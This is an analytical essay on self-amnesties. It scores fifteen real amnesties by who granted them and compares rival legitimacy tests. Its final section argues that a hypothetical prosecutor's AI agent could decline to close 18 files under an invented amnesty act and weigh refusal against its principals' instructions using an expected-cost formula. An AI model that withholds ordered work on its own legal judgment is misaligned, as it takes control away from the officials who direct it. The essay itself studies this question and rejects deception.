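The FARC's fighters gave up their weapons in 2017 because they believed the state would keep its side of the accord. Soldiers have confessed to murders that investigators might never have proved. Neither group can take back what it gave. In 2017 Congress tried to make the state's promise credible by amending the constitution to require state bodies to carry out the accord in good faith for three full presidential terms, until 2030. But Congress can amend the constitution again, which is the weakness the general in the invented example feared.

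Gómez's amendment tried to protect people who had relied on the SJP. The SJP's final decisions would have stood, nobody would have faced harsher treatment because their case had moved to another court, and victims would have kept their rights. Abolishing the SJP without these protections would be much worse, since an amnestied guerrilla could face a new trial for rebellion, though he could still argue that the state cannot withdraw an amnesty it has already granted.

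The amendment would have left gaps in the unfinished cases and in the supervision of sentences. The seven FARC leaders' timetable runs to February 2034, almost six years after the proposed closing date. The amendment left a future law to decide who would supervise them, and the Senate committee removed a body that could have monitored compliance for up to 20 years, according to El Espectador's *Se hundió en Senado el proyecto para limitar la JEP en 2028*. Senators who wanted real sanctions for the FARC should have worried about this, because an unsupervised sanction without prison is close to the impunity that Gómez complains of.

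Carolina Corcho, a left-wing senator, argues that closing the chambers would fail the soldiers who had submitted to the SJP and told the truth. They would lose the court that was going to settle their cases and might remain exposed to international proceedings. Evidence gathered by the SJP would have stayed valid after a transfer, so a new judge could have considered a soldier's confession while his waiver was still undecided.

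Closing the SJP early would help defendants who deny the charges. The SJP expects to finish bringing charges by February 2027, and Rojas predicts that about 90 per cent of the accused will admit responsibility at hearings. The rest face trial and up to 20 years in prison. If they expect the court to close in 2028 and their cases to wait in overloaded courts, they have much more reason to deny the charges. The promise of a law for convicted soldiers also encourages denial, as Malan's acquittal did in South Africa.

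Colombia also made a commitment to the ICC in 2021, when the court's prosecutor closed a 17-year preliminary examination of the country, partly because Colombia was dealing with the crimes itself. Their agreement allows the prosecutor's office to reconsider that decision if the state seriously obstructs this work, which is why Ramelli took a budget dispute to The Hague. Reconsidering would not quickly lead to arrests, but it could put senior officers at greater risk than the SJP does, and a Colombian waiver would not bind the ICC.

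## Testing an amnesty by who grants it to whom

If Colombia's president frees soldiers convicted of forced disappearance, his critics will say that the state has forgiven itself. People made the same complaint about amnesties in Chile, Peru and South Africa, but they did not always mean the same thing. Some meant that the killers had signed the law themselves, others that the killers' allies had signed it, or that the killers had forced others to sign it. These claims need different evidence, and one can be true of a law while another is false.

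### Three versions of the test

The grantor test therefore has three versions. An amnesty fails a version if the statement after its name is true.

1. Overlap: at least one person who helped to make the grant would otherwise have risked prosecution for crimes it covers. If *G* is the set of grantors and *B* the set of beneficiaries, *G* and *B* have a member in common.
2. Control: the beneficiaries had the means to force the grantors to agree, or to stop a refusal from taking effect.
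3. Membership: the grant needed the votes or signature of a group that belongs to the same institution or party as the main beneficiaries. The state counts as one institution, so a parliament that excuses its own country's soldiers fails.

Applying the overlap version requires knowing who voted for or signed the amnesty and who could have been prosecuted without it. Parliaments usually publish how their members voted, but an amnesty stops the investigations that would show who was at risk of prosecution, as happened in Fujimori's Peru.

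The control version of the test requires judging what the beneficiaries would have done if the grantors had refused, using evidence such as who commanded troops and who held enough seats. The answer is often a matter of degree, because a threat can make refusal harder without making it impossible.

Membership is the easiest version to check, since party lists and service records are mostly public. Its weak point is the word "main", because a reciprocal law helps both sides and somebody has to decide whose benefit counts most. The sensible choice is the group that the law protects from trial for most of the grave crimes or, if it covers no grave crimes, the group that makes up most of the people it frees.

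Checking the test's answers also requires a standard that does not depend on who grants the amnesty. A reasonable one counts an amnesty as wrongful if it frees people from liability for grave crimes without requiring anything of them that would benefit their victims, such as a confession or reparations. Someone who thinks torturers must always stand trial would want a stricter standard, which would change some of the results.

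### Afghanistan, 2007

Afghans elected a parliament in September 2005, four years after the fall of the Taliban. Many of the winners were commanders from the wars of the previous 25 years, or their allies. One was Abdul Rasul Sayyaf. Human rights investigators accused his fighters of killing and abducting civilians in the Afshar district of Kabul in 1993. Another winner was Burhanuddin Rabbani, who was president at the time of those attacks.

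By the end of 2006 these men had some reason to worry. President Hamid Karzai had launched an official plan for dealing with past abuses, and human rights groups were naming commanders they wanted put on trial. On 31 January 2007 the lower house approved an amnesty for everyone who had taken part in the wars. The upper house approved it in February, and thousands of the commanders' supporters rallied for it in a Kabul stadium.

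Karzai sent the text back, and in March parliament passed a revised version. It barred the state from prosecuting any faction involved in hostilities before the interim government took office in December 2001. Armed opponents of the new state, including the Taliban, could get the same protection if they stopped fighting and accepted the constitution. The revision also preserved individuals' right to bring claims against other individuals for particular crimes.

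This last clause gave victims little. A widow could accuse a commander herself, but the state could not do it for her, and he might still have armed men and a seat in parliament. Karzai had assured human rights groups that he would not sign the law, but it appeared in the official gazette with a date in late 2008. The public learned only in early 2010 that it was in force.

The law fails all three versions of the test. Accused commanders sat in the chamber that voted for it, their factions supplied much of its support, and a president who depended on them for security could delay the law but not stop it. The law also shows that an election does not prevent a self-amnesty. Afghans had elected these legislators, but many had voted in districts where the candidates' gunmen were the local authority, and the voters had never voted on an amnesty.

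Defenders of the law said that the government could not survive a quarrel with the commanders, which may have been true in 2007. But the commanders already held office, so they were no longer giving anything in exchange for protection. The law also offered amnesty to the Taliban, who had a real choice between fighting and making peace. Few of their leaders accepted it, so the people who gained immediately were those who had written the law.

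### Spain, 2024

Spain's amnesty also came from an elected parliament, but it covered far less serious crimes. In October 2017 Catalonia's regional government held an illegal independence referendum. The Supreme Court convicted nine separatist leaders in 2019, and the government partially pardoned them in 2021. Carles Puigdemont, the regional president at the time of the vote, had fled abroad.

After the general election of July 2023, Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez needed the votes of two separatist parties, ERC and Puigdemont's Junts, to stay in office. They made an amnesty a condition of their support, according to Euronews (2026). Socialist deputies filed the bill on 13 November. Because it came from deputies, it avoided the public consultation and official reports that a government bill requires, although the justice minister had helped to prepare it.

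Junts had only seven of the 350 seats, but they were crucial to the majority of 176 (Brussels Signal, 2025). The Venice Commission's *Opinion on the Rule of Law Requirements of Amnesties* (2024) records that 178 deputies voted to begin debating the bill on 12 December. On 30 January, after the chamber rejected amendments that Junts wanted, Junts voted against the bill and it fell by 179 votes to 171, with seven fewer votes in favour than in December. Congress approved an amended text in March, and the law came into force in June.

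The law covers acts connected with the independence movement from November 2011 until the day the Socialists filed the bill. It excludes intentional acts that killed or seriously injured people, torture, and terrorism that intentionally caused serious human rights violations. It is therefore not supposed to excuse grave crimes.

The European Commission thought Spain's amnesty looked like a self-amnesty. It told the EU Court of Justice in December 2024 that "the votes of its beneficiaries were fundamental to its approval", according to *Amnesty as Seen by Advocate General Spielmann* (2026) by Cándido Paz-Ares, a Spanish law professor and critic of the amnesty. The Commission's wording was loose, because the people who voted were mostly the beneficiaries' colleagues rather than the beneficiaries themselves.

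The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, had already declined to say whether the amnesty was desirable or would achieve its purpose, which it regarded as political decisions. The Catalan newspaper El Nacional reports in *Venice Commission backs Catalan amnesty for reconciliation but disputes urgent processing* that the advisers accepted social and political reconciliation as a legitimate aim but objected to the hurried procedure. These judgements concern the law's purpose and how Congress passed it, and largely do not address the Commission's complaint about the beneficiaries' votes.

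Spain's Constitutional Court addressed the complaint when it upheld most of the law on 26 June 2025. As Paz-Ares quotes the judgment, a law that the parliament of a democratic state debates and approves "cannot be classified as self-amnesty", because self-amnesties belong to authoritarian systems or states in transition. This test is too simple. Peru's 2025 amnesty also came from an elected Congress, and by the court's reasoning a democratic parliament full of accused members could grant itself an amnesty without it counting as a self-amnesty.

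Dean Spielmann, the advocate general who advised the EU Court of Justice on the case, gave a better reason in November 2025. He also associated self-amnesties with authoritarian rulers on the eve of a transition, but he added that the beneficiaries of Spain's law were not members of the government or legislature that made it. He therefore saw "no direct link between the exercise of political power and the benefit". Spain's amnesty passes this version of the test, which looks for overlap between those who grant an amnesty and those who benefit from it.

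Paz-Ares attacks this reasoning with hypothetical cases. He argues that Spielmann would surely have called the law a self-amnesty if the separatist deputies had themselves faced prison, and probably also if it had freed their parents or children. Paz-Ares then asks why it should matter that the law was instead meant to free their party leaders, who controlled the deputies' careers and had negotiated the text. Parliament's code of conduct recognises conflicts of interest that arise through another person.

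This is a strong argument for the membership version, which Spain's amnesty fails. The usual reply is that parliaments exist to strike bargains between publicly known interests. Paz-Ares quotes another Spanish law professor, García Albero, who accepts that an official trading favours this way would have a conflict of interest but thinks legislation is an exception. That exception would also protect Fujimori's Congress, so it cannot cover all legislation.

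On 16 July 2026, the EU Court of Justice upheld the law in its main judgment on the terrorism charges, *Associació Catalana de Víctimes d'Organitzacions Terroristes (ACVOT)* (2026), which does not use the word "self-amnesty". The judges relied on the law's aim of reducing political tensions, its limitation to one movement and period, and its exclusion of serious human rights violations. They also noted that an advocate general's reasoning does not bind them, so they did not adopt Spielmann's definition. Their approach is much closer to the scope test.

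In a second judgment on the same day, *Sociedad Civil Catalana* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union reviewed the law's procedures only for faults that could undermine the whole judicial system. It objected to one point, insisting that a judge who has asked it a question must be able to wait for the answer, even if the amnesty law gives her only two months to decide.

The argument about votes has drawn attention away from the beneficiaries who had used force for the state. The Venice Commission cites a newspaper estimate that the bill would help nearly 400 people, including 73 police officers. The law excludes torture and degrading treatment, but not treatment below a minimum level of severity, so some officers accused of mistreating separatists could benefit. The Catalan National Assembly, which campaigns for independence and so has an interest in the matter, claims that judges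 have applied the amnesty quickly to the police and narrowly to separatist leaders. The Supreme Court did rule that the law does not cover the misuse of public funds of which Puigdemont was suspected, so the law failed to help the leader of the party with the deciding votes.

### Fifteen amnesties and their scores

The table applies the three versions of the test to Afghanistan, Spain and thirteen earlier amnesties, using what people know now, not what they knew when the laws passed. The second column gives the answer the test should reach.

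| Amnesty | Wrongful by the standard above? | Overlap | Control | Membership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile, 1978 | Yes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Brazil, 1979 | Yes | Unclear | Fails | Fails |
| Argentina, 1983 | Yes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Argentina, 1986 (Full Stop) | Yes | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Uruguay, 1986 | Yes | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| South Africa, 1992 | Yes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
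| El Salvador, 1993 | Yes | Unclear | Fails | Fails |
| Peru, 1995 | Yes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Sierra Leone, 1999 | Yes | Unclear | Fails | Passes |
| Afghanistan, 2007 | Yes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Peru, 2025 | Yes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| South Africa, 1995 | No | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Colombia, 2016: guerrillas' amnesty | No | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Colombia: soldiers' waivers | No | Passes | Passes | Fails |
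| Spain, 2024 | No | Passes | Passes | Fails |

The overlap version identifies five of the eleven wrongful amnesties, misses three and gives no clear answer on three. The control and membership versions each identify ten and miss one, but the membership version also wrongly flags three other amnesties, while the control version wrongly flags one.

Checking whether the grantors and beneficiaries overlap does not catch Argentina's Full Stop law, Uruguay's amnesty or Peru's 2025 law, because none of the legislators who passed them is known to have needed the protection. In Argentina and Uruguay elected politicians gave in to officers they had reason to fear, and in Peru they rewarded men they admired. Other cases are unclear because evidence is missing or the grantor is poorly defined. Alfredo Cristiani's government passed El Salvador's 1993 law, but prosecutors did not accuse him over the army's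 murder of six Jesuit priests until almost thirty years after it passed, and he denies the charge. In Sierra Leone the rebel leader signed the peace agreement but had no vote in the Parliament that made it law, so the answer depends on which act counts as the grant.

The control test misses Peru's 2025 law because no general could have forced Congress to pass it, while the membership test catches it because the state was excusing its own forces. The membership test also catches Argentina's Full Stop law for that reason, but it is right partly by luck, since the Congress that passed that law had been the officers' enemy.

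Testing whether the grantor and recipients belong to the same group misses Sierra Leone. The government belonged to neither the Revolutionary United Front nor the mutinous army units that fought alongside it, so the Lomé pardon looks like generosity towards an enemy. Testing whether the recipients had control over the grantor catches this case, since Kabbah had no army that could keep the rebels out of the capital. Colombia passes this second test because its voters rejected the first accord and the FARC went back to negotiations instead of war. The difference between the two cases is real, but an observer in 1999 or 2016 would have had to guess at it.

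Every version of the test wrongly flags South Africa's 1995 amnesty as a self-amnesty. There is overlap between grantors and beneficiaries, because senior ANC members sat in the Parliament and government that made the law and later applied for amnesty themselves. The version based on control also flags it, because the interim Constitution had already promised amnesty and left the new Parliament free to decide only the conditions. Those conditions made the amnesty defensible, but the test does not take them into account.

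A test that checks only whether the people granting an amnesty belong to the same group as those receiving it would wrongly flag Colombia's waivers and Spain's amnesty as self-amnesties. Colombia excused its own soldiers, but independent judges decide each case and require the truth in return. In Spain, the separatist parties helped their own leaders, but the offences mostly involved ballot boxes, public money and street protests. Critics can fairly complain that Sánchez traded the amnesty for office, but that complaint is about political corruption, not impunity for killers.

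These scores depend heavily on how one classifies South Africa's 1995 amnesty. Someone who thinks that no confession can replace a torturer's trial would call it wrongful, and then overlap and control would have no false alarms. The fifteen cases are also famous, most of them because of atrocities, and the test would do much worse on ordinary amnesties. For example, new French presidents used to mark their election with a law that cancelled minor traffic offences, so any deputy with an unpaid parking fine who voted for it was granting himself an amnesty.

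### Three imaginary cases

Real cases leave doubts about motive and power that invented ones can remove.

Suppose that a dictator chooses a civilian to succeed him, helps her win an election, and retires. A month later she grants him an amnesty out of gratitude. She committed no crimes, so the amnesty does not cover the person granting it. She has never belonged to his party or army, and he no longer commands anyone, so he could not force her. If they agreed on the amnesty before he stepped down, it is natural to treat her promise as the real grant, made while he could still demand it. If they never discussed it, the amnesty looks more like a bad decision than a self-amnesty.

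A successor's debt to the outgoing leader does not by itself show that an amnesty is a self-amnesty. South Africa's new Parliament owed its existence partly to de Klerk's decision to give up power, yet it attached conditions he did not want. The deciding question is whether the successor could have refused the outgoing leader and remained in office, so the control version of the test gives the right answer if it is applied to the time of the promise.

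Suppose two armed factions have each massacred civilians, and each controls half of a federal country. The northern assembly grants amnesty to the southern faction's fighters, and the southern assembly grants amnesty to the northern faction's. Each law passes the overlap and membership versions of the test, because each faction has forgiven only its enemies, but together the laws have the same effect as a single law in which both factions forgive themselves.

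The obvious correction is to judge the two laws as a single amnesty if neither assembly would have acted without the other. The grantors and beneficiaries are then the same people, so the amnesty fails the test. But every reciprocal peace agreement fails for the same reason, including those that end wars on decent terms. Depending on what counts as a single amnesty, the test therefore either misses the swap or rules out decent peace agreements. It cannot avoid both mistakes, because telling the two cases apart requires considering the massacred villagers' families, who are neither grantors nor beneficiaries.

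In the last case, a ruler fills a legislature with obedient people who have hurt no one and belong to no party. They debate an amnesty for his secret police for three days, a few of them vote against it on his instructions, and the speaker signs it. The law passes the overlap version of the test. It fails the control version, but only if the person applying the test knows that the debate was a sham, which the ruler has taken care to hide. It would help to know whether this legislature has ever refused him anything he cared about. Brazil's Congress in 1979 is a harder case, because some members did defy the generals. A legislature can be partly free, and the test doesn't specify how much freedom is enough.

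This law fails the membership version of the test because the secret police belong to the state. It would still fail if a free parliament had passed it after a real debate.

### Rival tests

In *The Legitimacy of Amnesties under International Law and General Principles of Anglo-American Law* (2002), the law professor Ronald Slye sorts amnesties into four types, mainly by what they do. Amnesic amnesties conceal crimes and protect the people who committed them. Compromise amnesties do the same for most perpetrators but give victims some truth or relief. Corrective amnesties undo an injustice, for example by freeing people jailed for their opinions. Accountable amnesties make their beneficiaries answer for what they did in some way other than a trial, and give something to the victims. South Africa's amnesty comes closest to this last type.

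Slye requires an accountable amnesty to have a democratic origin, but also such things as a public reckoning and a chance for victims to question the perpetrators. His typology handles the false alarms well. It puts South Africa and Chile at opposite ends, although both fail every version of the grantor test, and it can class Lomé as a compromise because the agreement provided for a truth commission and a fund for victims. But some of its labels assume an answer to the dispute. Supporters of Spain's amnesty would call it corrective because they think the courts treated a political disagreement as a crime. Opponents think the crimes were real, and the typology gives no way to settle that disagreement.

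William Burke-White, another American lawyer, focuses on who grants the amnesty. His *Reframing Impunity* (2001) applies a theory that explains what states do by whom their governments represent. He argues that governments that represent their people more fully tend to grant narrower amnesties, and that courts have more reason to respect these. The tendency toward narrower amnesties is plausible, since a parliament has to face the victims at the next election, while a junta answers to its officers.

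But a general tendency cannot settle how to judge a particular law. Uruguay's voters twice upheld an amnesty for the military, and Peru's elected Congress has protected soldiers more than once. Most victims in Uruguay were left-wing militants, and most in Peru were poor Quechua-speaking villagers, groups that the majority distrusted or ignored. A government can represent most of its people well and still sacrifice the interests of a minority. Burke-White's approach is most useful for judging how freely a legislature acted, which is hard to do with the grantor test alone.

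The Transitional Justice Institute's *The Belfast Guidelines on Amnesty and Accountability* (2013) combines many factors. Eighteen experts drafted it, including Slye, Mallinder and the former TRC commissioner Yasmin Sooka, and none could record a dissent. It defines self-amnesties as those that regimes responsible for grave abuses adopt unilaterally. Such amnesties are "prima facie illegal and illegitimate", meaning they are presumed so unless someone shows otherwise. This definition is narrower than any of the three versions above because "unilaterally" excludes negotiated amnesties and "responsible" requires evidence about the regime. It would cover the Argentine junta's amnesty but probably not the one from Peru's Congress in 2025.

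The guidelines also include questions about which crimes and people an amnesty covers, whether its dates were chosen to suit one side, what the beneficiaries must do, and whether an independent body decides who qualifies. Approval by voters can add to an amnesty's legitimacy but cannot make an unlawful amnesty lawful. Where a government that represents the majority has abused a minority, the guidelines suggest that each affected community should have to approve the amnesty separately. Separate approval is the best answer to Burke-White's difficulty, and to the swap between two factions, because it gives a vote to people who would lose from the bargain.

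The drafters say the guidelines are "not structured as a checklist" and that some factors may matter more than others in a particular case. This flexibility suits a mediator designing an amnesty, but it is less helpful to someone judging a finished one, since two careful people can weigh the factors differently and disagree about the result. The grantor test is cruder, but people who disagree about its answer usually disagree about a fact, such as who controlled Congress, that further evidence could settle.

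### A warning sign

The grantor test is best understood as a warning sign, because every version misclassifies some amnesties. South Africa's 1995 amnesty fails all three versions, although it was not wrongful. Among the wrongful amnesties, overlap and control miss Peru's 2025 law, and membership misses Lomé. Requiring an amnesty to pass all three versions would catch all eleven wrongful laws in the table, but it would also flag three of the four others, which is too many to be useful. Control is the most accurate version when the facts are available. Membership is the most practical at the start, because anyone can check it on the day a law passes.

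The best second question to add to the test is whether the amnesty covers grave crimes. More than half of the conflict-related amnesties in PeaceRep's data do not, so this question clears them, along with the French parking fines. It also catches Lomé, which the membership version misses. People can usually answer it from the text by looking for a list of exclusions like those in the Spanish and Colombian laws, although a vague phrase such as Brazil's "related" crimes can cover grave crimes without naming them. On the table alone, a question about conditions would do better, because it would clear South Africa's amnesty and Colombia's waivers, while a question about crimes clears only Spain's. But the table is weighted toward atrocities, so it includes few of the amnesties that a question about crimes would clear.

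The third question, for a law that fails the grantor test and covers grave crimes, is what the beneficiaries must do and who decides whether they have done it. The grantor matters again here. South Africa's 1992 and 1995 acts both required applicants to specify their offences, but only the 1995 act, written by the policemen's former enemies, required them to do so in public.

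## Whether an AI system could use the test

Governments may soon hand much of the routine work of prosecutors' offices to AI agents, programs that pursue a goal by taking actions on a computer, such as searching records, drafting letters and filing documents. If a government does this and then passes an amnesty, the agents will close the cases. It therefore matters whether they could work out who granted the amnesty to whom, and what they should do with the answer.

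### Law-following AI

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents serve the people they work for only within the law and refuse illegal instructions. It contrasts such agents with "AI henchmen", which break the law whenever this helps the people they work for and is likely to go unpunished. Agents would have legal duties but no rights. In government and other high-stakes settings, deployers would first have to show that an agent follows the law. Agents would not have to obey every law perfectly, since core criminal and constitutional law matters far more than jaywalking rules.

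The case is strongest in government because an official who abuses his power can go to prison, and a program cannot. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine an AI prison warden that forges a doctor's note to stop the medicine of a prisoner who insulted a guard. Missing the doses permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. In an American state with strong legal immunity, he could sue a human warden but would have nobody to sue if the warden were a program. They also point out that an aspiring dictator needs soldiers, police and clerks, some of whom may refuse to help him, an obstacle that loyal software would remove.

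In *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) summarise a meeting of more than forty scholars at Cambridge. They list likely pardons, legal immunity and the state's habit of paying its officials' damages among the reasons why punishment after the fact restrains officials weakly.

A law-following agent would be a good defence against a future amnesty. Killing a prisoner remains murder whatever parliament does next year, so the agent should refuse to help even if the officers expect an amnesty. The 2025 article considers letting agents predict how a court would rule, but adds that the prediction should not count on bribing a judge or persuading the president to grant a pardon. By the same reasoning, it should not count on a future amnesty.

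### When rulers change the law

The difficulty begins once the amnesty is in force, because the law then requires the murder case to be closed. A decree that authorises killings in advance is a worse problem, because an agent that follows only that country's statutes would have no legal ground for refusing to help.

Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, see an advantage in having legislators keep the rules up to date. When legislators amend a law, the standard the AI system should meet changes too. But this also means that a congress can rewrite the system's limits overnight, as Peru's did for its judges in June 1995.

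O'Keefe and colleagues prefer law to values chosen by AI companies because law has more legitimacy "in a republic", where a bill needs wide support and courts can review it. This is a good argument for most laws, but a self-amnesty removes the conditions the argument depends on, particularly when the same legislature also bars judges from reviewing the amnesty.

Kolt and colleagues think a well-designed system clearly would not comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. They find other cases harder, such as a tax law that harms a minority too weak to change it by voting. They also warn that a system that chooses which laws to follow could make the law less certain, apply it unequally and in time erode the rule of law. Prosecutors and judges already exercise some discretion of this kind, they add, so the problem is not new.

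An amnesty for torturers is closer to the clear cases than the tax law is, but it differs from an order to torture. South Africa's amnesty covered torture and was defensible, yet an agent that refused to apply any amnesty for grave crimes would have refused to apply it.

Kolt and colleagues suggest that AI systems could be aligned with international human rights law where national law violates it. This has a legal basis for amnesties in Latin America, because the Inter-American Court of Human Rights has told national judges not to apply amnesties that block the punishment of grave crimes. An agent assisting such a judge could set the amnesty aside while still following the law. However, it would be using the scope test and would not need to ask who granted the amnesty. Elsewhere the international rule is less firm, and even in Peru the Constitutional Tribunal may soon require judges to apply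 a law that the Inter-American Court has told them to ignore, so an instruction to follow the law does not settle which court the agent should follow.

The workshop proceedings focus more on too much obedience than on unjust laws. Participants discussed what happens when software enforces rules that legislators never expected anyone to enforce fully, and whether an agent should read a law by its words or by its purpose. That choice matters for amnesties, since Chilean courts limited the 1978 decree by reading it narrowly, while Brazilian courts protected torturers by reading "related" crimes broadly. An agent that reads an amnesty narrowly can leave a murder case open without declaring the law illegitimate.

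### What AI companies' own rules cover

AI companies publish rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec, as Kolt and colleagues note, requires compliance with applicable laws and ranks instructions in a chain of command. The late 2025 version also rules out uses such as torture, crimes against humanity and persecution. These bans would have to be stretched to cover an amnesty, because an agent that closes a torture file does not itself torture anyone.

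The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models comes closer to the grantor test. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help anyone gain or hold power illegitimately, and to judge legitimacy by whether the process is widely recognised as fair, whether courts, elections or the press can hold the powerful to account, and whether the powerful act openly. If the law changes so that it no longer protects checks and balances, Claude may still give weight to their purposes, such as stopping powerful people from escaping accountability.

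These criteria handle some hard cases better than the grantor test. South Africa's 1995 act fails all three versions of the grantor test, but Parliament held public hearings on it, the High Court could review decisions, and applicants normally had to confess in public. Peru's 1995 laws do badly on every criterion. The Lomé pardon, which the membership version does not flag, does badly on process because the rebels obtained it by force.

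The criteria are also vaguer. Critics of Spain's amnesty would call trading it for votes an unfair process, while supporters would call it ordinary parliamentary politics. None of the three criteria concerns who benefits. They are meant for people who are gaining or keeping power, and an amnesty for retired soldiers, like Peru's in 2025, may give nobody any power. A model could reasonably treat such a law as outside the rule.

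### Closing the files

Suppose the police and army of an invented country put down a wave of protests. Two years later, the state prosecutor's office has 340 open files from that time. In 322 of them, protesters are accused of blocking roads, damaging property or fighting with the police. In the other 18, officers are accused of killing or torturing 41 people.

Parliament passes a National Harmony Act granting amnesty to "all persons" for offences connected with the disturbances, except those committed for personal gain. Prosecutors must close the files within five days, and no court may review a closure. On the morning the act takes effect, the chief prosecutor instructs the office's AI agent to close every file the act covers.

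| Question | Where the agent can look | What it finds |
|---|---|---|
| Which crimes does the act cover? | The act | No exclusion for killing or torture |
| What must the beneficiaries do? | The act | Nothing |
| Who benefits? | The office's own files | 322 protesters and 18 officers; every grave crime involves an officer |
| Who voted for it? | The parliamentary record | The governing party, by 61 votes to 48, at a night sitting with no committee hearing |
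| May courts review it? | The act and the constitution | The act forbids review, but the constitution lets judges set aside unconstitutional laws |
| Did anyone who voted for it risk prosecution? | The files and the press | A colonel says that the interior minister, who voted for the act, gave the order to shoot; nobody has questioned the minister |
| Could the officers have forced the vote? | The press | Rumours of unrest in the barracks |

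Unlike a newspaper reader, the agent can see from the files what each beneficiary is accused of. Only officers are accused of grave crimes, so they count as the main beneficiaries, even though almost 95 per cent of the beneficiaries are protesters and a government spokesman could truthfully call the act an amnesty for the opposition. The governing party's votes passed the act, so it fails the membership version of the test.

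The agent lacks the evidence to apply the other two versions of the test. The version based on overlap between grantors and beneficiaries depends on whether the minister gave the order, and the control version depends on what the army would have done if parliament had refused. Prosecutors could question the minister to find out whether he gave the order, but the agent has been instructed to end the only investigation in which they could do so.

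The agent could still write a useful note for a human reader, which would be much better than only stating that the act is a self-amnesty. The workshop proceedings suggest judging a legal AI system partly by whether its statements come from sources a reader can check. They also describe programs that set out a legal argument step by step, so that a reader can see which step is weak. A note in that form would give the vote, the page of the record and the number of files, and would mark the claim about the minister as one man's unconfirmed statement.

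### Four responses

The agent can close the 322 protest files without much difficulty, since hardly anyone objects to an amnesty for blocking a road. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights drew the same distinction within El Salvador's amnesty, leaving it in force for rebellion. The agent still has to decide what to do with the other 18 files.

An AI system told to close cases under an amnesty law could comply. That would respect parliament, and a human clerk would probably do the same, but software would do it much faster. Judge Saquicuray refused to apply Peru's first amnesty law the day after it came into force. If a program had closed every case on the first morning, there might have been nothing left for her to rule on.

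The agent could close the files and record an objection. Peruvian prosecutors reopened their cases after 2001, and a clear record of what each file contained would help anyone who had to do the same. The record is useful only if the office cannot quietly delete it. It also won't help the victims if later courts treat the closures as final, or apply the rule that a defendant gets the benefit of the most lenient law.

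Asking for a court ruling is better if there is a credible court to ask. An AI agent cannot normally start a case, so a human prosecutor would have to request the ruling. The act forbids review, but a judge can still decide whether the constitution allows that prohibition. The five-day limit is a warning sign because it would force prosecutors to close the files before any court could answer. The EU Court of Justice objected to the deadline in Spain's amnesty law for a similar reason.

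Finally, the agent could decline to close the 18 files and tell the chief prosecutor why. He could then close them himself in an afternoon. The refusal would not save the cases, but a named person would have to sign the closures, and a later court could ask him why he did. The 2025 article argues that human staff are valuable partly because some of them may refuse, and the agent's refusal would return that choice to a person. If the office no longer has anyone who can do the work by hand, though, the agent's refusal would in effect veto an act of parliament, which is much harder to defend.

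In this example, the agent should probably close the protest files, hold the other 18, give the chief prosecutor a note with its sources, and ask for a ruling. It should not pretend to have closed the files or secretly send them to a journalist, because an agent that deceives its office whenever it distrusts a law would be dangerous under good governments as well as bad ones.

### What each mistake costs

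The fifteen amnesties scored earlier give a rough idea of how far a failed grantor test should change the agent's estimate. The membership version flags ten of the eleven wrongful amnesties, but also three of the four others. If the agent starts by treating the new act as equally likely to be wrongful or not, the chance that it is wrongful after failing is

(10/11) ÷ (10/11 + 3/4) = 0.55.

That is barely better than tossing a coin. The control version scores 0.78, flagging ten of the eleven wrongful amnesties and only one of the four acceptable ones, but the agent had no good evidence about control. Adding the question about grave crimes clears Spain's amnesty and raises the membership figure to 0.65. A question about conditions would separate the two groups perfectly, but only because the table counts an amnesty as wrongful partly for having no conditions. With only four amnesties in the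 acceptable group, reclassifying one would change all these figures considerably.

Now let *p* be the chance that the act is wrongful, *C* the harm of helping a cover-up, and *D* the harm of obstructing a decent amnesty. Complying has an expected cost of *pC*, and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*D*. Refusing is better when

*p* > *D* ÷ (*C* + *D*).

If the two harms are equal, the agent should refuse when *p* is above one half, so 0.55 is just enough. If obstruction is twice as harmful, *p* must be above two thirds, and neither 0.55 nor 0.65 is enough. Whether the agent should refuse therefore depends at least as much on the relative size of the harms as on the test.

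Colombia shows how large *D* can be. The guerrillas' amnesty passes every version of the test, so an agent using it would not have interfered while the fighters were handing in their weapons. The soldiers' waivers fail the membership version. If agents throughout the justice system had refused to process them because the state was excusing its own men, a private who had already confessed to his part in a killing would have lost the benefit he confessed for. Other soldiers would then have had good reason to keep quiet, and the victims' families would have learned less.

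Peruvian courts closed the Barrios Altos case under a self-amnesty in July 1995, and Peru had no final conviction of a state agent until 2006. Witnesses die and memories fade, so even a later annulment cannot fully undo the harm. Delaying the closure of a file by a few weeks does much less harm, unless an armed group is waiting to see whether the government keeps its promise. Let *p* be the probability that an amnesty is a self-amnesty, *C* the harm of wrongly complying with it, and *d* the harm of waiting for an independent court to decide. If the court would decide correctly, asking it is better than complying whenever *pC* is greater than *d*, which will often be true even when the AI agent has only a modest suspicion.

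An AI system's mistakes would also spread further than a judge's. The Peruvian judges who declined to apply the recent impunity laws did so one at a time, so a mistake by one did not decide the other cases. If every prosecutor's office used the same model, it would tend to give the same answer everywhere. O'Keefe and colleagues raise a similar worry about a single judge whose ruling could change the behaviour of every law-following agent at once. They suggest sending such disputes to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country. A panel would also help with the agents' mistakes about amnesties, unless the government had barred judges from ruling on them.

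### Disguising the grantor

A drafter who knew that AI agents were using the grantor test could disguise who was granting amnesty to whom. The National Harmony Act already does this in a simple way, by putting 18 officers among 322 protesters. An opposition deputy could introduce the bill in exchange for a favour. Two provinces could each forgive the other's police, as in the earlier example of the two assemblies. Parliament could also set a condition that is easy to meet, such as registering with a commission made up of the minister's friends.

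A drafter could block prosecutions without passing a law called an amnesty. Argentina set a deadline for prosecutions in 1986, and Peru moved cases to military courts in 2026. An AI system that looked only for laws called amnesties would miss both. It would do better to look for any measure that stops ordinary courts from trying people for grave crimes, although that would also flag many legitimate changes to court procedure.

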